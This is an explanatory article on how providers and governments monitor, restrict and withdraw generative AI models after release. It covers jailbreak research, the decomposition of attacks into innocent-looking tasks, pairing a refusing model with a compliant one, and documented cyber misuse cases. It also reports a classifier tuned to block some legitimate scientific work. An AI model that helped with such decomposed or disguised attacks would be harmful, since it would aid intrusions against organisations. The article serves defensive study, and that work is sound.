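# Monitoring, restricting and withdrawing generative AI models after release to counter misuse

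## What does it mean to monitor, restrict or withdraw a generative model?

A generative AI model is a computer system that produces text, images, sound or program code in response to a request. The best-known ones power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can misuse the same abilities that make these models useful. For example, a model that drafts good business letters can also draft convincing fraudulent ones. The company that develops a model and offers it to others, called the provider, tests it before release and tries to make it resist misuse. Some misuse still occurs, and the provider or a government then has to act on a model that people are already using.

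Post-release monitoring means collecting and studying information on how people use a released model and what harm follows. Access control means setting rules on who may use the model, which of its abilities they may use, and under what checks. Withdrawal means ceasing to supply the model. How much of this is possible depends mostly on whether the provider releases copies of the model or keeps it on its own computers.

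### Hosted models and open weights

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, a very large set of numbers used to compute an answer to a request. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users send requests through a website or an app, developers' programs send them through an application programming interface (API), and both receive only the answers. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

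The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access to models, starting with those that nobody outside the company can use. Next come apps and APIs, then APIs that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), then downloadable weights, and finally weights, training data and code together. The provider loses the most control when the weights become downloadable. A provider that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off accounts, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the provider has none of them over downloaded copies.

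In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

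Many people run open-weight models on rented cloud servers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) observes that the host still receives usage data in that case, although the model's provider does not. When someone runs a model on private hardware, nobody else receives usage data. The provider must then rely on indirect signs, such as the kinds of abuse found on comparable hosted models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concedes that these signs do not make up for the missing data.

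Providers still publish weights because doing so lets researchers study the model directly, developers adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

### Testing and safeguards

Before release, a provider measures what the model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology, and has people try to make it misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, put its model Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and outside adversarial testing before the launch in June 2026. The red-teaming took thousands of hours, and the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute joined in.

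The tests inform the safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the model, which the provider trains to refuse such tasks. Others are separate from the model, such as a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In Fable 5's variant of this, the system passed certain questions about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacked the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest tasks.

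Classifiers can wrongly flag harmless requests or users, which is called a false positive, and they can miss harmful ones. Anthropic told Axios that it had deliberately set Fable 5 to err towards false positives, even though this diverted some legitimate scientific and security work. Users can also try to get round a model's safeguards with techniques called jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after launch, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that it suspected perfect resistance was not currently possible.

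Providers therefore combine several safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make misuse very difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that this approach is used across the industry, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Open-weight models have fewer safeguards from the start. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Trained refusals remain part of the weights, but enough fine-tuning can undo them.

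### From a banned account to a shutdown

When the safeguards of a hosted model fail, the provider has more choices than leaving it up or taking it down. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) catalogue these choices, borrowing from cybersecurity incident response. They sort the measures by what each restricts: particular users, the frequency of use, the model's capabilities or features, the purposes it may serve, and finally its availability to anyone. They had catastrophes in mind, such as engineered pathogens, but the measures also apply to ordinary crime.

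Suppose a fraud ring uses a hosted model to write messages in a bank's name and keep up the conversation with anyone who replies.

A provider should prepare its response long before anyone misuses its model. O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages, beginning with preparation. In this stage, the provider lists the threats it expects, decides what evidence will trigger a response and settles who has the authority to act. As an example of such authority, they mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to pause production. The provider also writes into its contracts that it may restrict the service, and agrees with customers in safety-critical work on what they will fall back on if it does.

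Monitoring comes next. In the invented case, a classifier flags forty accounts that keep asking for near-identical letters, and the bank sends a complaint. An analyst has to work out whether this is a real incident, a false alarm, or harmless activity that looks like misuse, such as the bank's own security team producing samples for staff training.

If the incident is real, the provider moves to execution: it alerts the authorities, judges how severe the incident is, contains the damage and then addresses the cause. The mildest step is to ban the forty accounts, by internet address or by verified identity. Almost no honest users notice, but the ban may not stop the ring for long if it can open forty new accounts by the evening.

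A provider can cap the number of requests per hour. This makes fraud that depends on volume slower and more expensive, but it has the same effect on the work of honest businesses that send many requests.

Restrictions on features target the abuse more precisely. The provider could filter out answers that look like messages from a bank. It could also switch off fine-tuning, or shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, so that the model can't keep track of a long deception. A restriction on use cases would go further and prohibit a whole purpose, such as automated messages to bank customers, and might also remove the model's access to outside tools such as email. To enforce it, the provider has to know who its customers are and what they do.

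O'Brien and colleagues' scheme includes rollback to an older model as a fallback for customers while the provider repairs the new version, not as one of the five categories. Rollback suits cases where the new version introduced the problem, as with GPT-4o. It would do little against the fraud ring unless the older model wrote noticeably worse letters.

Shutdown also varies in severity. The provider can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve. Any of these would be far out of proportion to forty fraudulent accounts. Shutdown is more likely than the targeted measures to break the applications that customers have built on the model and drive those customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries it could also lead to deaths.

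The last stage is recovery. The provider tests the fix, ideally with outside auditors, restores what it restricted, tells its customers what happened and examines why it didn't anticipate the ring in its planning.

This sequence is only roughly in order of severity. Allowlisting, which limits a model to approved users, is a user-based restriction in the catalogue, like banning a single account, but it can shut out nearly everybody. O'Brien and colleagues intend the measures to be combined. For example, outside auditors might keep the ability to fine-tune a model while everyone else loses it. The measures are meant for hosted models, and O'Brien and colleagues call these restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released ones.

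### Withdrawal and recall in law

Product law had terms for taking products off the market long before chatbots existed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers the safety of consumer products in general, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal keeps a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims at "the return of a product" that consumers already have.

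The purpose of a recall is to stop people from using a faulty product, temporarily or permanently. Users of a hosted model have nothing to return, but the provider can still stop them from using it by closing the API or disabling the app, which is much faster than collecting physical products. If the software is inside a device, an update over the internet can often achieve the same result.

The drafters of the EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came round to this only in part at first. The original proposal stayed close to the toaster. Recall meant "achieving the return to the provider" of an AI system that users already had, and withdrawal meant preventing its "distribution, display and offer". The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is broader on recall:

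- **Recall** is any measure that aims at an AI system's "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use", where the system has already reached deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.
- **Withdrawal** is any measure that aims to stop an AI system "in the supply chain being made available on the market".

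The consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that Parliament and Council amended other definitions there in 2026 but did not change these two.

Under the Act, a company that switches off a chatbot for its existing customers has therefore recalled it, at least as far as those customers are deployers. Most people would call this a withdrawal, but the Act uses that word more narrowly. Both definitions concern AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. The Act has a separate term, general-purpose AI model, for the model inside, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The added words about disabling fit a hosted service very well but fit downloaded weights badly, because the provider cannot disable somebody else's copy.

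### The comparison with drugs

Medicines, which fall outside the EU's general product rules, offer a second precedent, with much more emphasis on monitoring after approval. Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which monitors the effects of drugs across the population and links them to what individual doctors observe. It can then add a warning label or, in the extreme case, remove the drug from the market. They want governments to build something comparable for AI by connecting information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Connecting this information is important because tracing a fraud victim's loss to the model that wrote the letter requires both the complaint and the provider's logs.

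The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows what such surveillance can achieve and how slow it can be. The FDA approved it in 1999. Researchers soon suspected a link with heart attacks, but these are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one could not tell whether the drug had caused it. The decisive evidence came from a trial that Merck was running to find out whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about twice the rate of patients on a placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004.

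As with drugs, tests of AI models before release can miss harms that are slow or that depend on how people use the product in real life. But the comparison with Vioxx fails for deliberate misuse. Vioxx harmed the people who took it. They wanted to stay well, their doctors could report what happened to them, and a warning would have led many of them to stop. When a fraudster uses a model, the harm falls on a victim who usually doesn't know which model was involved, or that there was one. The fraudster knows but has every reason to hide it, and a warning label won't deter someone who intends the harm.

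The test in ordinary product law is whether a product is safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The AI Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but misuse is harder to foresee with a generative model than with a toaster, because some people deliberately work against the model's safeguards and change method each time one holds.

Withdrawing a model also differs from withdrawing a drug. When Vioxx was withdrawn, patients could take another painkiller, and the withdrawal succeeded if that one was less harmful to the heart. A fraudster who loses access to a model can also look for a replacement, which is known as substitution, but will prefer one with weaker safeguards.

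## Why does misuse get past testing before release?

To stop the fraud ring before release, a provider would have to train its model to recognise a fraudulent bank letter. That is difficult because a good fraudulent letter reads like a genuine one, mentioning a problem with the account and asking the customer to follow a link. The fraud is on the linked page, which is not part of the model's input.

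More testing would not help with that. It would help with some of the other reasons misuse gets through, though less than one might expect.

### The same request from honest and hostile users

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that whether an answer does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it. The model usually has neither piece of information, so it can't reliably make the right decision, however well its provider trains it. A model that never helped with phishing (messages that trick people into opening a malicious link or file) would have to refuse to write any emails, including those for marketing departments.

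Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples also involve requests that look harmless. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, without needing the model to write anything false. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

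Many abilities used in software security are dual-use, meaning they can serve both good and bad ends. Asking a model to find and fix a flaw in a program reveals where the flaw is, which is also what someone needs to know to exploit it. According to the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (the document a provider publishes on a model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI allows people to use the models to look for vulnerabilities in code. It prohibits long automated attacks that chain several flaws together against other people's live systems. Here again, the model often can't check who owns a system or whether the owner has agreed.

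Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing regardless of who wrote the message. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but corrected themselves after a reader objected. A model can't verify consent, so it has to refuse all intimate images to block these. Many developers accept that restriction, but hardly anyone would accept a model that refused to write emails to prevent phishing.

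The correction is more useful than the essay's title because it replaces a question of principle with the practical questions of how many honest users want the same thing and how much they lose if nobody can have it. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies similarly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures make sense inside the model and others around it, and he finds blanket statements for either side unhelpful. His reply is strongest for abilities that are dangerous in nearly anyone's hands. Very few people have an honest need for a finished program that spreads by itself through a widely used system, so honest users lose little if a model refuses to write one.

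The biology example is also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on pathogens was already available online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since compared non-experts who used leading models with non-experts who had only the internet. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high in the group with models. A written protocol is still far from a weapon, but the models clearly provided help that the internet alone did not. The original argument still seems right for letters, code reviews and news summaries, where testing the model alone cannot show whether a given answer will do harm.

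### Rare failures in a billion requests

Suppose that the harmful purpose is obvious and that the safeguards nearly always work. One request in 100,000 gets through, at random. A tester sends 3,000 requests. The chance that none of them gets through is

(1 − 1/100,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.97

so 97% of the time the tester finds no failure. After release, users send a billion requests, and at the same rate about 10,000 get through. For a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, the tester would have needed about 300,000 requests.

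The figure of 10,000 failures holds only if users send the same mix of requests as the tester, and most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If only one in a thousand were harmful, a billion requests would still produce about ten failures, although the tester saw none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the load on deployed models at billions a day.

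They also propose a way to see further with a small test. A model's answers vary when someone repeats the same query, so a query that produced a refusal once may produce something harmful on the thousandth attempt. Instead of recording a pass or a fail, they estimate the probability *p* that each query draws out the harmful behaviour. The chance of at least one harmful answer from *n* queries is then

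1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

and the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for most of it. The useful discovery is that these highest values grow in a regular way. After the transformation −log(−log *p*), they rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. One can fit the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

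Jones, Tong and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. That is coarse, but much more informative than a clean test result. Across all the settings they tried, forecasts of the single most dangerous query were too low about a third of the time, which is more worrying than being too high.

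These forecasts and the arithmetic above assume that attackers don't adapt, but a real attacker who is refused rewords the request and tries again. With a success rate of one in 100,000, somebody who sends 100,000 blind attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should need far fewer. Once attackers find a weakness, they can reuse it and share it, so the original failure rate becomes a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

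Testers also automate their attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red team tested a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team's software sent the model thousands of prompts until it produced the recipe. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

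But a single harmful answer is rarely enough for a serious attack. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one, the attack takes much more effort and the quality of the work falls. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can keep using, than about isolated failures.

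### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

Attackers may not need a jailbreak. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether two models together could produce something that neither would produce alone. Each experiment paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complied but lacked the skill. The capable model received only harmless requests, so its safeguards had nothing to block. As a control, the researchers had each model try the whole task alone, both in one go and divided into parts.

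| Task | Models | Best success rate of either model alone | Success rate combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working code with a deliberate security hole | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 43% |
| The same | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 50% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images of unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |

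The researchers emphasise the jump from 3% to 43%. The Mistral result is less dramatic, because that small model completed about a quarter of the tasks without help. In another experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to lower a reader's opinion of a politician. Using the two models together worked better than using either alone, and the advantage grew from 5% to 33% when the tweets had to work on two readers at once. But GPT-4 simulated the readers, so this is weak evidence about how well the tweets would persuade real people.

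GPT-4 also graded the code, and another model had written the programming tasks. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt acknowledge both weaknesses but argue that better grading would not eliminate increases this large. Their study shows that combining models would still work for misuse if jailbreaks did not. It doesn't show that this was the easiest method in 2024, because they did not try hard to jailbreak the capable models.

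Success rates generally rose when either partner was stronger, and both kinds of model have improved greatly since. UK AISI put the lag of open models behind the best closed ones at four to eight months in 2025. The compliant partner is now far more capable than Llama 2 was, which strengthens the pair but also means an attacker has less need of the other model.

By 2026, providers were planning for this kind of misuse. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that a user can combine steps that are each permissible "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", so it assesses the risk of the whole operation. A separate OpenAI post on the model's development describes work to help its safeguards take account of context from several conversations. That should help when all the pieces pass through OpenAI, but it can't help with pieces that the attacker takes to another company's model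 or to one run at home.

Test results also go out of date, because each new model from any provider can be combined with models already in use, including those that passed every test at release. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt want providers to keep testing a model for as long as it is available.

### Abilities that appear after release

A model can also become more capable without anyone releasing a new one. Users connect it to a web browser, find better ways to phrase requests, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. They also build scaffolds, software that divides a long task into steps and lets the model use tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published benchmark results for techniques of this kind, without new experiments, and estimated how much more computing power a developer would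 need for training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

UK AISI has since measured the effect of scaffolds directly. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard set of software engineering problems by almost 40%, compared with the best model in a minimal set-up. Historically, a new model in a minimal set-up did not match the previous generation's best scaffolded model. The gap is closing in more recent results, but UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds are becoming less important or the test has become too easy.

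UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, which raised its performance on cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate while processing about 13% as much text as it needed with a basic one. Such improvements would make an attack cheaper and more likely to work.

These abilities may have been in the model all along, and the tests may have failed to bring them out. The difference hardly matters to the provider, which chooses its safeguards based on test results. OpenAI, for instance, sorts its models into capability levels and adds protections at each level. If the tests underestimate a model, the provider may release it with protections meant for a weaker one. OpenAI calls its results for GPT-6 Astra a lower bound, since other prompts, further fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more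 capabilities.

Restricting fine-tuning and built-in tools on a hosted model only partly limits this. Customers write their own scaffolds and have months or years to improve them, while the testers had weeks.

### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions roughly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The effort required has changed, however. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the biological misuse safeguards of one leading system, but more than seven hours to do the same with another released six months later, both between 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took less time because a publicly known technique still worked on it, whereas the later one required a new technique.

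Resistance to jailbreaking has improved very unevenly. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and UK AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other purposes. Some recent systems from other companies could still be jailbroken with basic techniques that anyone can find, and open-weight models were also jailbroken quickly. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes the gains to how much money and effort a company spends on defence.

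The 2026 jailbreak times for cyber misuse are also measured in hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its next family, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model at first solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite all the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it received, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

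These times don't predict how long an ordinary criminal would take. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its testers could read the exact wording of the policy, follow the reasoning of the system that monitored the conversation, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, none of which an outsider can do. The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 also doesn't establish a trend, because the subject, the model and the testers' tools were all different.

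For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either in this way would cost more than $14,000.

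GPT-5.6 Sol resisted several hundred thousand automated prompts from FAR.AI, which simulated a low-effort attacker recombining known techniques, but UK AISI's experts, who had inside knowledge, got past its safeguards within hours. FAR.AI adds that an expert who learns from each attempt could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. A determined criminal group probably falls somewhere between FAR.AI's simulated attacker and UK AISI's experts, and it can also choose the $58 model instead.

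Later models have improved again. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover only the models' trained refusals. OpenAI's separate monitors also miss some harmful cases. In tests for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult examples, they caught about 95% of the harmful biology cases and 81% of the cyber cases.

How much a particular jailbreak matters is a separate question, which became contentious with Fable 5. When Anthropic put that model back into service, it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks. It has since reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level for the successor model, Fable 5.1.

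### What testing achieves

When testers report a jailbreak before release, the provider can block it before criminals find it. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Providers can also retest old attacks on each new model, as OpenAI did with Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). FAR.AI found that all the weaknesses in its tests were of known types that other companies already had defences against. Routine testing could therefore remove cheap jailbreaks, such as the $58 ones, even if it never removes the expensive ones.

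UK AISI expects that any dangerous ability will eventually become cheap to develop, and that some models that have it will be poorly protected. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which attackers can easily get the ability, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, that may be the most time defenders get for many abilities.

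Testing can also tell defenders what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor think this should be its main purpose, since any model can be misused. They would rather have testers build the strongest attack they can and measure how far it gets. They would give this job to outsiders because they doubt companies will do it well on their own. A company that discovers a kind of misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

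UK AISI now runs tests of this sort. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested them on a simulated company network. Both models found a way in, although security specialists had reviewed the design and nobody had planted one.

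## How much do released models help people who write malware or spread disinformation?

Two models with their safeguards off broke into UK AISI's simulated network. This is weak evidence of how much they would help a real criminal, who might have managed without them. That added help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available to them.

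Most published figures measure how often people misuse AI, not how much it helps them. Zhou (2025) reported that Microsoft had found more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Many legitimate organisations could probably report a similar increase in their own use of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) estimates how much AI helped, based on how it changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. But Anthropic's investigators can't observe the same operation without AI, so they have to estimate how it would have gone.

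### Break-ins with a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, a programming tool in which the model can run commands itself, to steal data and extort the owners. According to The Japan Times (2025), the scheme affected at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, with ransom demands from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers a criminal who sold AI-generated ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

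The following month, Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

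The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one operator could in theory supervise twenty or more such jobs at once.

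The model also caused the attackers problems. It often overstated its findings, reported login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

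The figure of 80 to 90%, often quoted as a measure of uplift, is the share of the work that the model did. GTG-1002 was well funded and relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which skilled people can run by hand, so the model mainly saved labour. That matters less to a state, which can hire more hackers, than to a criminal who works alone.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved very few people. One French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. The activist used Claude through stolen API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer), so the requests looked like those of the keys' owners. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political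 opinions from one campaign platform, and also built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

Other cases in the report involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they broke into a software supplier to reach its customers and collected access tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

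A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents searching security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, though these may not all be real, since the model had made things up before.

The hardest case for defenders is a group that Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Detection used to slow attackers down because they had to stop and build new tools, but this group had automated much of that work.

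Anthropic concludes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier. That is the judgement of the company that sells the model, but the numbers of victims and the speed of the campaigns support it. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, which are all familiar methods. Anthropic also found that the cyber operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and that none used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Withdrawing only the most capable models would therefore not have stopped any of these operations.

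These are selected cases, and Anthropic says they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of them (560) had used the model to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in. Most of the attackers therefore wanted help preparing for an intrusion rather than carrying it out.

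Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The score also measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack would have worked without AI. The change in what people asked for is more informative. Requests related to exploring a compromised network and extracting data became more common, while requests to develop tools became less common.

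### Malware that calls a model

In all these cases, a person or an agent directed the attack from outside. Malware can also request new code or commands from a model while running on the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first examples its analysts found.

| Malware | What it uses a model for | Status in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
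| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to evade antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts to explore, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands to collect documents and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching the victim's machine for more passwords and keys | Used in operations |

The PROMPTFLUX malware attracted attention because it was designed to keep rewriting its own code, but that function was switched off and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. It also depended on Gemini, Google's hosted model, so Google could disable the accounts and projects behind it.

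APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models, probably with stolen credentials, so Qwen's developer had no account to close. QUIETVAULT also didn't require the attacker to have an account with a model developer, because it used AI tools that the victim had already installed.

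PROMPTSTEAL requested simple commands that its developers could have written into the program. Having a model write them while the malware runs makes it less predictable, but lets the attacker do little that was previously impossible. Attacks on previously unknown flaws are more concerning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that its analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The analysts recognised a model's style in the code's textbook explanations and invented severity score, but they did not think the model was Gemini. Google told the software's maker, and this may have stopped a planned mass attack.

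### Experiments with and without a model

A controlled experiment can show what people would achieve without a model by giving the same task to similar people with and without one. Phishing is the simplest case. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) cites a 450% increase in the rate at which people click on malicious links when attackers use AI, but the size of the increase depends on the baseline. In a 2024 experiment on 101 people, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found that 12% clicked on the link in a generic phishing email, compared with 54% for personalised emails, whether written entirely by AI or by human experts. The AI was therefore no more persuasive than an expert. Its advantage for something like the bank fraud ring is that it can cheaply write personalised emails to far more people than experts could.

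Break-ins are harder to study because they require more skill and take longer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the research institute RAND, describes a randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use AI tools. The trial focused on lower-skilled attackers and was designed to measure separately how much AI helped people at different skill levels.

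In RAND's next experiment, reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, publicly available models solved every hacking challenge in a set, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human supervisors did little beyond dealing with stuck processes. Both novices and fairly technical people had been unable to complete some of these tasks with 2025 chatbots. If a model can complete a task with almost no human help, a novice who uses it gains nearly all of its capability.

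This applies to the challenges, which are self-contained puzzles with a flaw to find. In a real company, nobody has confirmed that there is a way in, and staff may notice the attempt. RAND also points out that such tests leave out the help defenders get from AI.

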